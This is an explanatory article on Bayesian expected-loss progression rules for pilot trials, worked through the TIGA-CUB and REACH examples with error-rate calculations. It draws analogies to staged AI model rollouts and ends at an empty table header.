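# Bayesian expected-loss gates for staged AI rollout, and whether their error rates can be stated in advance

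## Pilots, stages and the error rates of a decision rule

An expected-loss gate is a rule for deciding whether a project should move from a small stage to a larger one. Before any data arrive, the people responsible assign a loss to each kind of mistake. They then use the data to choose the option with the lowest average loss, taking into account what they still do not know. *Bayesian design and analysis of external pilot trials for complex interventions* (Wilson, Wason and colleagues, 2021) sets out such a rule for medical research, where a small pilot study often comes before an expensive trial. Companies that release AI systems in stages face a similar decision each time they open a new model to more people.

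Because the rule is explicit, its designers can find out before they use it how often it will go wrong. They simulate many pilots in which they know the truth, apply the rule to each one and count the mistakes.

### What a pilot trial decides

A randomised controlled trial assigns patients to treatments by chance and compares the results. In a pilot trial, researchers run the planned trial, or part of it, on a smaller scale to see whether the full version can work. They check, for example, whether enough patients join, keep to the treatment and still respond to follow-up six months later. An internal pilot is the first phase of the main trial, while an external pilot is separate from it, with a clear gap between the two and no pooling of outcome data. Pilots are usually too small to show a treatment's effect, and the reporting guideline for them advises against testing whether the treatment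 works.

After an external pilot, the trial team must decide whether to go ahead with the main trial. Wilson and colleagues list three ways to get this decision wrong. The team can proceed to a trial that turns out to be infeasible (a false go), discard a treatment that was suitable for a trial or could have been made suitable with changes (a false stop), or require changes that were unnecessary or could not help (needless rework).

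To guard against such mistakes, researchers set progression criteria in advance. These are thresholds that a pilot's results must reach for the project to proceed. Each criterion concerns an endpoint, a quantity measured in the pilot that bears on the decision. DECISION+, a pilot of a training programme for family doctors on antibiotic use, had four criteria. At least half of the practices contacted had to take part, at least 70% of the recruited doctors had to attend all three workshops, mean satisfaction had to reach 65%, and each questionnaire had to be missing less than 10% of its data.

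Many teams now use two thresholds per endpoint to sort pilot results into red, amber and green. Red means stop, amber means go ahead only after changes to the treatment or the trial design, and green means go straight to the main trial. *A Digital Inclusion Intervention to Improve Access to a Digital Health Intervention*, a pilot with a target of 40 people, classed recruitment as red below two participants a month, amber at two or three, and green above three.

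Guidance on pilots calls for written criteria for proceeding to the main study. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) extended the standard checklist for trial reports to pilots and added an item on the prespecified criteria for judging whether, or how, to proceed. ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* still lists a pilot extension alongside the revised main checklist. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) asks funding applicants proposing pilot studies for "clear progression criteria to the substantive study" in *Research for Patient Benefit* (2025), and repeats the wording in a later call for nurses and midwives, *RfPB Under-represented disciplines and specialisms* (2025). Scotland's funder, the Chief Scientist Office, has a similar rule in *Development pilot and feasibility studies*.

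Fixing progression criteria early is meant to guard against bias. Mellor, Albury and colleagues (2023) point out in *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* that a team that sets its targets after seeing the results may be too optimistic about the main trial. But a 2019 review, cited in *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial*, found clear criteria in fewer than 20% of the randomised pilot protocols published between 2013 and 2017.

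There is less agreement on how binding the criteria should be. Mellor and colleagues call them guidelines rather than rules, and think a red result should draw attention to a serious problem without necessarily ending the project. DECISION+ took this approach. Only 24% of the practices agreed to take part, less than half the target, and the investigators concluded that the protocol needed changes. That may well have been sensible, but the published error rate of a decision rule applies only if the committee is bound to follow the rule.

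### Stages and gates in an AI rollout

Companies rarely release a new AI model to everyone at once. They typically start with their own staff, then run a limited pilot with chosen customers, then expand to a growing share of ordinary users, and finally make the model generally available. Each step is a stage, meaning a fixed set of users or amount of exposure. A gate is the decision at the end of a stage about whether the system moves to the next one. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both started releasing models to select partners first.

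The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models also includes phased access among its examples of safety measures, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Registered users get access first, and access widens after successful monitoring. Under Measure 4.2 of the code, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories decide whether to proceed based on whether they deem the systemic risks acceptable. If they do not, they must reduce the risks before proceeding, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. AI companies' own safety policies have a similar structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that they include conditions for halting a deployment and capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk without new safeguards.

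The verdicts carry over from medicine fairly well. A false go means releasing a system that makes too many serious errors, and a false stop means shelving one that was good enough or would have been after a repair. Amber also has an equivalent. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described pausing internal access to a model after new kinds of failure appeared, then building new tests and safeguards before redeploying it.

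An external pilot ends before the main trial begins, whereas the stages of a rollout can follow one another within days, and the early users usually keep the system. This difference matters for the statistics because it makes a rollout more like an internal pilot in this respect. But if engineers change the model between stages, the earlier data come from a different version of the system.

### Nine out of fifteen

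Eldridge and colleagues warn that a pilot can miss a strict threshold through chance alone. A small example shows how large the effect is.

Fifteen people in a pilot receive a new treatment, and the researchers count how many adhere to it. They consider a true adherence rate of 50% too low for a main trial and a rate of 70% good. The true rate is the one they would see with an unlimited number of patients. They can't observe it with only fifteen, so they decide to go ahead if nine or more adhere.

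If each person adheres independently with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* adherers follows the binomial formula:

P(*k*) = C(15, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(15 − *k*)

Here C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of fifteen. At *p* = 0.5, all 32,768 patterns of adherence are equally likely, and 9,949 of them contain nine or more adherers, so a poor pilot passes 30% of the time. Summing the formula over zero to eight adherers at *p* = 0.7 gives a 13% chance that a good pilot fails. These two error rates, calculated before anyone sees the data, are the rule's operating characteristics.

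| Rule for "go" | Poor pilot (true rate 50%) goes ahead | Good pilot (true rate 70%) stops |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more of 15 | 30% | 13% |
| 10 or more of 15 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 or more of 15 | 6% | 48% |
| 33 or more of 53 | 5% | 9% |

The example comes from Wilson, Hudson and Brown (2024), *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria*, which gives 0.28 for both error rates. The table shows the exact binomial values instead, because no single threshold on fifteen participants produces 28% for both. Wilson and colleagues are still right that a threshold on a pilot estimate is mathematically a hypothesis test and has error rates whether or not anyone computes them. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, and only more data reduces both. They calculate that a pilot needs at least 53 participants to keep the errors within 5% and 10%.

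A true rate of 60% falls between poor and good. The nine-of-fifteen rule passes such a pilot 61% of the time, and neither verdict counts as an error, because the researchers never said which they would want. The error rates therefore depend on the thresholds chosen for poor and good, so readers need to see both.

Some teams plan this way. The protocol for *Mindful self-compassion to reduce stigma among individuals diagnosed with lung cancer (MSC-LC)* counts retention of 75% as feasible and 50% as not feasible, and sets similar pairs for recruitment, attendance and fidelity to the treatment. It derives a minimum of 62 participants from a 5% one-sided error and 90% power (the chance that a good pilot passes). The digital-inclusion pilot had no formal power calculation, but its red and green thresholds still have error rates.

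A gate that requires a pilot to meet several criteria can reject good pilots too often, even when each criterion is reasonable on its own. Suppose there are four criteria, and a good pilot independently fails each one 10% of the time. The chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

### Putting a price on mistakes

Choosing a row of the table means deciding which mistake is worse, and by how much. A loss function makes that judgment explicit by assigning a numerical loss to each decision under each true state of affairs. For example, a false go could have a loss of three units because it wastes a trial, a false stop a loss of one, and a correct decision a loss of zero.

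The researchers also need a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about the unknown rate before the pilot. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the rate can only be 50% (a poor treatment) or 70% (a good one), and they consider the two equally likely. Ten of the fifteen participants adhere. A poor treatment would produce exactly ten adherers 9.2% of the time, and a good one 20.6% of the time. Because the two rates started out equally likely, the probability that the treatment is good is now 20.6 / (20.6 + 9.2), or 69%. The updated distribution, 69% good and 31% poor, is called the posterior.

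The expected loss of a decision is its loss averaged over the posterior. Going ahead has an expected loss of 3 × 0.31, or about 0.92, and stopping has an expected loss of 1 × 0.69, or 0.69. The researchers should therefore stop, even though the treatment is more likely good than poor. If eleven participants had adhered instead of ten, the probability of a good treatment would have been 84%, and the researchers should have gone ahead. With these losses and this prior, minimizing expected loss is therefore equivalent to the eleven-of-fifteen rule, which has a false-go rate of 6% and a false-stop rate of 48%.

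The error rate here depends heavily on the prior. With the same losses, a team that began 80% confident in its treatment would go ahead at nine adherers, and a poor treatment would then pass 30% of the time. A company keen to launch a product might sincerely hold such a prior. Wilson and colleagues recommend a deliberately vague prior for analysing the real data, partly because regulators are unlikely to accept the sponsor's own beliefs at that point.

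### Unknowns that matter only indirectly

In this example the adherence rate is a substantive parameter, an unknown that would change the decision if the researchers knew it. Other unknowns, which statisticians call nuisance parameters, affect only how informative the data are. They can make a stated error rate inaccurate without changing which decision is correct.

Suppose the fifteen participants come from three clinics, five from each, and the staff have so much influence that either all five patients at a clinic adhere or none does. The pilot then has only three independent observations, and it reaches nine adherers only if patients adhere at two or more clinics. A poor pilot passes 50% of the time instead of 30%, and a good one fails 22% of the time instead of 13%. The average adherence rates and the correct verdicts are unchanged. The error rates rise because patients at the same clinic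 behave alike, and a pilot of this size can barely measure how closely they resemble each other.

AI pilots have less extreme versions of this problem. Employees of one client company may use a model for the same task, with the same instructions, and run into the same fault. If another language model grades the outputs, its mistakes become part of the measured error rate.

For readers to believe a table of an AI gate's error rates published before a stage begins, the team behind the gate would have to state what system error rate makes a system unfit for the next stage, how the pilot data arise, and what range it allows for the nuisance parameters. It would also have to follow the decision rule once the results came in. Even then, the table would cover only the endpoints the team had listed. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught the kinds of failures that led it to pause internal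 access in July 2026.

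## A child psychotherapy pilot: the expected-loss rule with two endpoints

The adherence example had a single endpoint, but most pilots have several. The 2021 method of Wilson and colleagues combines all the endpoints in one calculation, using the probability that the main trial would work, given the data, and the loss from each possible mistake.

Their simpler worked example is TIGA-CUB, a British pilot of psychoanalytic psychotherapy for children aged 5 to 11 with serious behaviour problems that had persisted after a parenting programme. The investigators planned to recruit 60 pairs of a child and their main carer. Half would get 12 weeks of therapy, and the other half would get usual care. Wilson and colleagues took two endpoints from this design. The follow-up rate is the share of all pairs who provide outcome data, and the adherence rate is the share of therapy pairs who stick with the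 treatment. They left out clustering and did not let a high rate on one endpoint make up for a low rate on the other.

### The loss table

The team first decides whether red, amber or green would be the right verdict for each possible combination of true follow-up and adherence rates. This divides the possible values of the substantive parameters into three regions, R, A and G.

The team then gives a weight to each of the three errors: *c*₁ for a false go, *c*₂ for a false stop and *c*₃ for needless rework. The weights add up to 1, so only their relative size matters. Together with the regions, they fix the loss of every decision:

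| Decision | Truth in R | Truth in A | Truth in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: stop | 0 | *c*₂ | *c*₂ |
| Amber: change, then proceed | *c*₁ + *c*₃ | 0 | *c*₃ |
| Green: proceed at once | *c*₁ | *c*₁ + *c*₂ | 0 |

Two cells each contain two errors. If the team proceeds immediately when the truth is amber, the main trial fails because it lacks the necessary changes, and the team loses a treatment that those changes would have rescued. If the team chooses amber when the truth is red, it pays for changes that could not help and then runs an infeasible trial.

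After the pilot, the team works out the posterior probability of each region: *p*R, *p*A and *p*G. Multiplying these by the rows of the table gives the expected losses:

- Red: *c*₂ × (*p*A + *p*G)
- Amber: (*c*₁ + *c*₃) × *p*R + *c*₃ × *p*G
- Green: *c*₁ × *p*R + (*c*₁ + *c*₂) × *p*A

The team picks the verdict with the smallest expected loss. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the posterior probabilities of R, A and G are 20%, 50% and 30%. Red then has an expected loss of 0.24, amber 0.20 and green 0.50, so the verdict is amber. The published paper's formulas for the expected losses swap *c*₂ and *c*₃, which would change the verdict in this example to red, so anyone applying the method should work from the paper's loss table instead.

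### A rule with one number in it

For TIGA-CUB, Wilson and colleagues drop the amber verdict. They count the main trial as feasible if the true follow-up rate is at least 80% and the true adherence rate is at least 70%, and as infeasible otherwise. With only two verdicts, needless rework cannot occur, so *c*₁ and *c*₂ add up to 1.

If *p*G is the posterior probability that the trial is feasible, going ahead now has an expected loss of *c*₁ × (1 − *p*G), and stopping has an expected loss of (1 − *c*₁) × *p*G. The rule is therefore to go ahead when *p*G is greater than *c*₁, because the first loss is then smaller. A team that sets *c*₁ at 0.2 is treating a false stop as four times as bad as a false go, and will go ahead if the probability of feasibility is above 20%.

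To calculate *p*G, the team needs a distribution for each unknown rate. The beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), is the usual choice. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), it narrows as *a* + *b* grows, and updating it takes only addition: each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 1 to *b*. Wilson and colleagues start the analysis from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If *x* of the 60 pairs complete follow-up and *y* of the 30 therapy pairs adhere, then:

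*p*G = P(Beta(1 + *x*, 61 − *x*) ≥ 0.8) × P(Beta(1 + *y*, 31 − *y*) ≥ 0.7)

With *c*₁ at 0.2, a pilot in which 50 pairs complete follow-up passes if at least 20 of the 30 therapy pairs adhere. With 48 or 49 completed follow-ups it needs 21 adhering pairs, with 47 it needs 22, and with 46 it needs 25. A pilot with fewer than 46 completed follow-ups or fewer than 20 adhering pairs fails regardless of the other endpoint. Some passing pilots fall short of the thresholds themselves, since 46 of 60 is 77% and 20 of 30 is 67%. They still pass because this team would much rather waste a trial than lose a good treatment.

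The multiplication assumes that follow-up and adherence are independent, which is doubtful because families who abandon the therapy may also stop answering researchers. Edginton, Walwyn and colleagues (2017) expected high treatment dropout and warned in the trial's protocol, *TIGA-CUB*, that it might affect the collection of follow-up data. If the two endpoints are positively correlated, a borderline pilot is more likely to clear both than the model predicts.

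### Simulating the pilot before it happens

The flat Beta(1, 1) is the analysis prior, which the team will use on the real data. To estimate in advance how the rule will perform, the team needs a second distribution, the design prior, which describes the rates the team actually expects. Wilson and colleagues justify using two priors by imagining that the analysis is done by someone who knows little about the treatment and relies on the data.

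According to the protocol, between 8% and 38% of participants in earlier studies of similar families dropped out of follow-up, and treatment attendance ranged from 40% to 95%. Wilson and colleagues used these ranges to set the design prior, with Beta(40, 10) for follow-up (mean 80%) and Beta(11.2, 4.8) for adherence (mean 70%). Under this prior, each rate has a slightly better than even chance of reaching its threshold, and the chance that both do is 0.28.

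The simulation has four steps:

1. Draw a true follow-up rate and a true adherence rate from the design prior, and note whether they make the main trial feasible.
2. Draw the results of a pilot of 60 pairs with those true rates.
3. Analyse the results with the flat prior, calculate *p*G and apply the rule.
4. Compare the decision with the truth and record any error.

After many repetitions, the share of simulated pilots with each error estimates the rule's operating characteristics. In the full version with three verdicts, these are:

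- False go: P(amber and R) + P(green and R or A)
- False stop: P(red and A or G) + P(green and A)
- Needless rework: P(amber and R or G)

Wilson and colleagues ran a million simulated pilots. With *c*₁ at 0.2, the probability of a false go was 0.19 and the probability of a false stop was 0.05. Random error in the simulation is negligible, since the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), is about 0.0004 for the false-go figure.

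Each of these numbers is the probability that the truth falls in a certain region and the rule gets it wrong. The design prior makes an infeasible trial 72% likely, so a false-go probability of 0.19 means that the rule passes about 26% of infeasible trials (0.19/0.72). Similarly, it stops about 18% of feasible ones (0.05/0.28). Wilson and colleagues describe the error rates available with 30 pairs per arm as broadly in line with those of conventional hypothesis tests. But a conventional test's error rates are conditional on the truth, and the rule compares less favorably when its error rates are calculated the same way.

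On these assumptions, the pilot is still worth running. With *c*₁ at 0.2, the expected loss would be 0.14 for a team that always went ahead without a pilot and 0.22 for one that always stopped. Running the pilot and applying the rule reduces the expected loss to about 0.08.

### Where the weights come from

One way to set *c*₁ is to ask the decision-makers to compare gambles. Suppose they face a certain false go. They can exchange it for a lottery that brings both a false go and a false stop with probability *p*, and no error at all otherwise. If *p* is tiny they should take the lottery, and if it is close to 1 they should refuse. They adjust *p* until they no longer care which they get. At that point the two options have equal expected losses:

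*c*₁ = *p* × (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

In TIGA-CUB the weights in the bracket add to 1, so *p* is *c*₁. With three verdicts, the remaining equation comes from a similar lottery that pairs a false go with needless rework. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking more questions than the algebra requires, to catch inconsistent answers.

The lottery is odd for a stop/go decision because no single decision can be both a false go and a false stop. It would be more natural to ask what chance of losing a good treatment is as bad as wasting a trial for certain. An answer of 25% also gives a *c*₁ of 0.2.

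Groups of decision-makers often find such questions hard to answer. As an alternative, Wilson and colleagues calculate the two error probabilities for values of *c*₁ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, plot them as a curve and let the team choose a point on it. This takes little extra computing because the posterior probabilities do not depend on the weights, so the same simulated pilots can be used for every value of *c*₁. With three weights, the team first discards any set of weights that another set matches or beats on all three error probabilities.

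A committee will probably find the curve easier than the lotteries, but *c*₁ then means something different. The team chooses it for the error rates it produces, instead of deciding how bad a mistake is before seeing those rates. The rates depend on the design prior, so if the prior is wrong, the curve is wrong too.

The same simulations can help to set the sample size. Wilson and colleagues varied it from 10 to 50 pairs per arm. Expected loss fell smoothly as the pilot grew, but with *c*₁ at 0.36 or 0.5, only false stops became less likely, while the false-go probability stayed about the same. The flat analysis prior probably explains much of this. Before any data, it gives follow-up a 20% chance of reaching 80% and adherence a 30% chance of reaching 70%, so the chance of a feasible trial is only 6%. A very small pilot can rarely raise that above 50%, so the rule seldom produces a go decision,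 and false goes are rare as a result.

### What the real pilot found

The real TIGA-CUB recruited 32 pairs instead of 60. *TIGA-CUB-manualised psychoanalytic child psychotherapy versus treatment as usual* (Edginton, Walwyn and colleagues, 2018) reports that 24 of the 32 carers completed the four-month follow-up, and 11 of the 16 pairs in the therapy group attended more than half of their sessions. With these results, the formula, adjusted for the smaller numbers, gives a 20% probability that the true follow-up rate is at least 80% and a 40% probability that true adherence is at least 70%. The product, *p*G, is 8%.

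With *c*₁ at 0.2, the team should stop under the rule. To go ahead, it would have to consider a lost treatment more than eleven times as bad as a wasted trial. Edginton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a confirmatory trial was feasible if it had funding for dedicated research therapists and the team refined recruitment, teacher follow-up and the treatment manual.

This doesn't show that they were wrong, because Wilson and colleagues chose the 80% and 70% thresholds for illustration and the trial's own criteria were different. The protocol required 75% of follow-up visits to be completed, and children and carers to attend more than half of the sessions. It also allowed a verdict of "feasible with revisions", which is close to amber, although Wilson and colleagues describe the criteria as simple stop/go thresholds.

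The calculation can show how much the verdict depends on choices that reasonable people might make differently:

| Follow-up threshold | Analysis prior | *p*G | Verdict at *c*₁ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Flat | 8% | Stop |
| 75% | Flat | 18% | Stop |
| 80% | Same as design prior | 17% | Stop |
| 75% | Same as design prior | 37% | Go |

The two changes reverse the verdict only when they are made together. Wilson and colleagues warn that the analysis prior can matter in a small pilot even when it is meant to be neutral. Here the flat prior is in effect pessimistic, because of its 6% starting point. A team that fixed the thresholds, the prior and *c*₁ in advance would at least have had to defend each choice before knowing which verdict it favoured.

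### The trouble with averaging over a prior

An error probability averaged over the design prior is called an assurance. The obvious objection is that the people who want the project to proceed usually write the prior. If a sponsor is 95% sure that its trial is feasible, the false-go probability cannot exceed 5% under any rule. Even a gate that let every trial through regardless of the data would have a false-go probability of 5% and a false-stop probability of zero.

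This kind of optimism is common enough. TIGA-CUB's investigators assumed in their planning that they could cut loss to follow-up to 10%, but it was 25%. Wilson and colleagues were more cautious than the protocol and centred their design prior on 20%.

The traditional alternative is to fix the truth at a particular value and calculate how often the rule errs there. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025), a paper on borrowing data from earlier trials, draws the same distinction for drug trials. The type I error rate, which is the chance of declaring success when a treatment has no effect, depends on fixed values of the unknowns, whereas an average over a design prior does not. For TIGA-CUB with 60 pairs and *c*₁ at 0.2, the binomial formula gives these probabilities:

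| True follow-up rate | True adherence rate | Main trial feasible? | Chance that the rule says go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | Yes | 97% |
| 80% | 70% | Yes, barely | 44% |
| 75% | 65% | No | 12% |
| 90% | 60% | No | 29% |
| Just under 80% | 100% | No | 79% |

This table does not use a design prior, so a sponsor's optimism cannot improve its figures. It shows a weakness that the average of 0.19 hides. A treatment with only 60% adherence has a 29% chance of passing if follow-up is excellent, because only 30 pairs provide the evidence on adherence.

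The Bayesian reply is that choosing fixed values also involves judgement. The last three rows all describe infeasible trials, but the false-go rate ranges from 12% to 79% depending on which row one chooses to publish. With a single endpoint, the natural place to look is just below the threshold, but two endpoints have a whole boundary, and somebody has to decide which points on it are realistic. Hardly anyone would expect every family to adhere while a fifth of them drop out of follow-up, and the design prior gives that combination almost no weight. Wilson and colleagues also argue that an average uses existing knowledge and has a more natural interpretation.

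The last row also shows a limitation of the loss table. A trial with a follow-up rate of 79.9% is barely worse than one with 80%, yet the table assigns the full loss *c*₁ to proceeding with it. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that losses that are constant within each region may not match what decision-makers care about. *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials* (Wilson, Hall and colleagues, 2025) replaces the table with a utility function that includes the average change in patients' outcomes, the costs of treatment and data collection, and the decision-maker's attitude to risk. This removes the sudden jump in loss at the threshold, but the team has to specify and defend more quantities.

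The two approaches are closer than the argument suggests, because a design prior that puts all its weight on one pair of rates turns the assurance back into a fixed-value error rate. A team can therefore run the same simulation under several priors, some spread out and some concentrated on a single bad case, and publish all the results. It should choose the bad cases carefully. If unfit trials fall far short under a prior, they are easy to catch and the gate looks good. A trial that falls only a little short, such as the one with 75% follow-up and 65% adherence, is a harder test.

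On balance, the objection holds against an assurance published alone. A reader who sees only "false-go probability 0.19" cannot tell whether it reflects a strict gate or a confident sponsor. The figure becomes informative when it is published with the prior probability of an unfit trial and a few error rates calculated at fixed values.

### What the FDA asks of Bayesian designs

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, published draft guidance that addresses this dispute, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The guidance is non-binding and mainly concerns trials meant to show that a drug is safe and effective, so it imposes no requirements on a feasibility pilot like TIGA-CUB. It is still a useful guide to what a sceptical outsider would want to see.

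The most common Bayesian success criterion in the guidance has the same form as the TIGA-CUB rule: the posterior probability that the treatment effect exceeds some minimum must exceed a threshold. The FDA describes three ways to justify the criterion. A sponsor can calibrate it to keep the type I error rate below a limit, typically 2.5%. It can rely directly on the posterior probability if the prior accurately reflects existing evidence. Or it can choose the criterion that minimises expected loss, with a loss function that covers both approving an ineffective drug and rejecting an effective one.

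Calibration would suit TIGA-CUB poorly. To keep the false-go rate below 2.5% for every infeasible combination of rates, *c*₁ would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.98. A trial with 90% follow-up and 80% adherence, well above both thresholds, would then go ahead only about 5% of the time. A regulator may want that much protection against an ineffective drug, but at the pilot stage it would stop almost every trial.

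Where the sponsor and the FDA agree to do without calibration, the guidance calls for operating characteristics that average over a prior. One is the probability that a positive conclusion is correct. For TIGA-CUB with *c*₁ at 0.2, that probability is about 55%. Out of every 100 simulated pilots, the rule gives a go decision in about 42, and the trial is feasible in about 23 of those. The guidance also separates the analysis prior from the design priors. The FDA expects a plausible range of design priors and says that sponsors should consider pessimistic ones. Sponsors should specify the analysis prior in advance and, if they rely on simulation, submit a full report with the code. The statistician Frank Harrell, in *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), welcomes the draft as the first time the agency has put forward purely Bayesian operating characteristics.

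*Is control of type I error rate needed* (2023) argues that calibrating Bayesian designs to a type I error limit produces an internally inconsistent hybrid. It proposes instead to control the probability that a declared success is false and the probability that a trial abandoned as futile would have succeeded. It says posterior probabilities keep both within their limits automatically, with no simulation beforehand. But that guarantee is an average over the prior, so it is only as trustworthy as the prior.

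Practice has been slower to change. According to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), most successful Bayesian submissions have used simulation to show that they control the type I error rate, and its authors know of no approved submission that relied solely on a posterior probability threshold. They also find that designs that maximise expected utility tend to inflate the type I error rate, and they expect regulators to judge case by case whether that is acceptable.

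## A care-home pilot: trade-offs, clusters and nuisance parameters

Wilson and colleagues left clustering out of their TIGA-CUB example and did not let one endpoint make up for another, but their second example, REACH, has both complications. REACH was a British pilot of MoveMore, a programme in which care-home staff encourage residents to move more in their daily routines. Because the programme changes how a whole home works, the investigators randomised homes instead of individual residents. Forster, Airlie and colleagues (2017), in *Research Exploring Physical Activity in Care Homes (REACH)*, planned for twelve homes, six in each arm, with an average of 8 to 12 residents taking part in each home.

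Three of the four endpoints that Wilson and colleagues use had traffic-light thresholds in the original design:

| Endpoint | Red | Amber | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average residents recruited per home | Fewer than 8 | 8 to 10 | 10 or more |
| Adherence (share of homes that deliver the programme) | Below 50% | 50% to 75% | 75% or more |
| Follow-up (share of residents who still provide data) | Below 65% | 65% to 75% | 75% or more |

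The fourth endpoint, potential efficacy, had no threshold. It is the average gain in physical activity among residents whose home carries out the programme properly.

### Regions instead of separate thresholds

Separate thresholds treat a pilot with 74% follow-up as amber whether it recruits 10 residents per home or 20. But home size and follow-up both determine how much information the main trial will collect, so a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Wilson and colleagues therefore draw regions on a graph of the two. If *f* is the true follow-up rate and *m* the true mean number of residents per home, the verdict is:

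- Red if *f* is below 0.6, or if *m* is below 20 − 15*f*
- Green if *f* is above 0.66 and *m* is above 22 − 15*f*
- Amber otherwise

With 100% follow-up, a result is red below 5 residents per home and green above 7. Both limits rise by 1.5 residents per home for every 10 percentage points of follow-up lost. The new regions are more lenient than the old thresholds in some places and stricter in others. In the comparison below, the old verdict is the worse of the two colours.

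| Residents per home | Follow-up | Separate thresholds | Trade-off regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | Red | Amber |
| 13 | 70% | Amber | Green |
| 10 | 75% | Green | Amber |
| 8 | 75% | Amber | Red |

Under these regions, a trial that loses residents must collect data from more of them than a trial with perfect follow-up. On the boundary of the red region, a trial with perfect follow-up needs data from 5 residents per home, while one with 80% follow-up must recruit 8, which gives data from 6.4. Requiring more data is reasonable because the residents who drop out differ from those who stay. *An intervention to increase physical activity in care home residents* (Forster, Airlie and colleagues, 2021) found that residents lost to follow-up in REACH were more likely to have dementia and had poorer physical function. Recruiting extra residents restores the numbers but does not remove that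 bias.

The second pair is adherence and potential efficacy, which together determine how much good the programme does in practice. Wilson and colleagues assume that residents get no benefit at all in a home that fails to deliver it. They set the minimum useful efficacy at 0.1, in units of roughly one standard deviation of activity, and would accept that minimum only if every home adhered. If *a* is the true adherence rate and *μ* the efficacy, Wilson and colleagues define the regions as:

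- Red if *a* is below 0.5, or if *a* is below 0.96 − 0.57*μ*
- Green if *a* is above 0.6 and also above 1.06 − 0.57*μ*
- Amber otherwise

The gap of 0.1 between the two lines reflects an assumption that changes after the pilot could raise adherence by up to 10 percentage points but could improve efficacy only slightly.

The formula doesn't match the paper's description of it. In the text, the exchange rate is 0.57 units of efficacy for each unit of adherence, so a programme with 90% adherence would need an efficacy of about 0.16 to be green. The formula has the rate the other way round and requires 0.28. An efficacy of 0.11 would be enough if the only aim were to keep the average benefit across all homes at 0.1. A committee that approved the text could be bound by a considerably stricter rule.

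Wilson and colleagues allow no trade-offs between the pairs, because a trial is worthwhile only if the programme works and the trial collects enough data to answer the question. The overall verdict is therefore red if either pair is red, green only if both are green, and amber otherwise. Judging the pairs separately also keeps the task manageable, because a committee can look at two flat graphs but not at a four-dimensional region.

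The separation is a simplification, however. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect to be detected, so a trial of a programme with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many residents. A strong effect could therefore compensate for small homes, within limits.

### Clusters and the three nuisance parameters

REACH also has three nuisance parameters: the variance of home size, the variance of activity between residents of the same home, and the intracluster correlation, which is the share of the total variation in activity that lies between homes. The last two enter through the model for each resident's activity:

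activity = *μ* × (1 if the home was assigned the programme and delivered it, otherwise 0) + home effect + resident effect

Residents of the same home share a home effect, which might come from a garden or an energetic manager, so ten residents of one home provide less information than ten residents of ten different homes. With *m* residents per home and an intracluster correlation of *ρ*, the effective sample size per home is *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). This is the number of independent residents who would provide the same amount of information.

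The REACH protocol shows how much this matters. Forster and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation with six homes per arm, accepting a 20% risk of a false positive:

| Intracluster correlation | 8 residents per home | 12 residents per home |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 79% | 87% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 78% |

Twelve residents per home at the higher correlation provide slightly less information than eight at the lower one. The formula gives effective sample sizes of 5.7 and 5.9 per home, so a small increase in the correlation, which nobody can observe directly, cancels out a 50% increase in recruitment.

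Wilson and colleagues put a design prior on all seven unknowns. The prior for the intracluster correlation has a mean of 0.05, with about a 10% chance that the true value exceeds 0.10. The prior for the variance of home size has a mean of 2.05, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 residents.

### Ten thousand simulated trials

Before simulating any pilots, Wilson and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of true values from the design prior and noted which region each fell into:

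| | Red | Amber | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home size and follow-up | 0.354 | 0.517 | 0.129 |
| Adherence and efficacy | 0.234 | 0.470 | 0.296 |
| Overall | 0.507 | 0.458 | 0.035 |

A green verdict requires both pairs to be green, and 0.129 × 0.296 is only about 0.04. On these assumptions, the team should expect to stop or make changes almost regardless of what the pilot finds. The middle row is doubtful, though, because the published prior and formula give shares of about 0.36, 0.26 and 0.38 instead. An efficacy prior with a standard deviation near 0.1, rather than the published 0.25, would come close to the reported figures.

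The simulation follows the same steps as in TIGA-CUB, but the analysis is much slower because, with clustered data, the team can't update the prior by simply adding successes and failures. It has to use Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that samples parameter values one step at a time, in proportion to their posterior probability. Wilson and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials and ran four chains of 5,000 steps on each, or 200 million steps for a single sample size. They discarded the first half of every chain. For each trial, the posterior probability of a region is the share of the remaining 10,000 draws that fall in it.

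Wilson and colleagues applied 254 sets of weights to these results and discarded 62 because another set gave lower rates of all three errors. The weight on a false stop largely determined all three error rates, and the split of the remaining weight between false goes and needless rework made little difference. They attribute this to their prior and regions, which make a false stop the most likely error.

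They highlight three sets of weights. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their error rates and prior shares:

| Weights: false go, false stop, rework | False go | False stop | Needless rework | Expected loss with pilot | Best fixed verdict without pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
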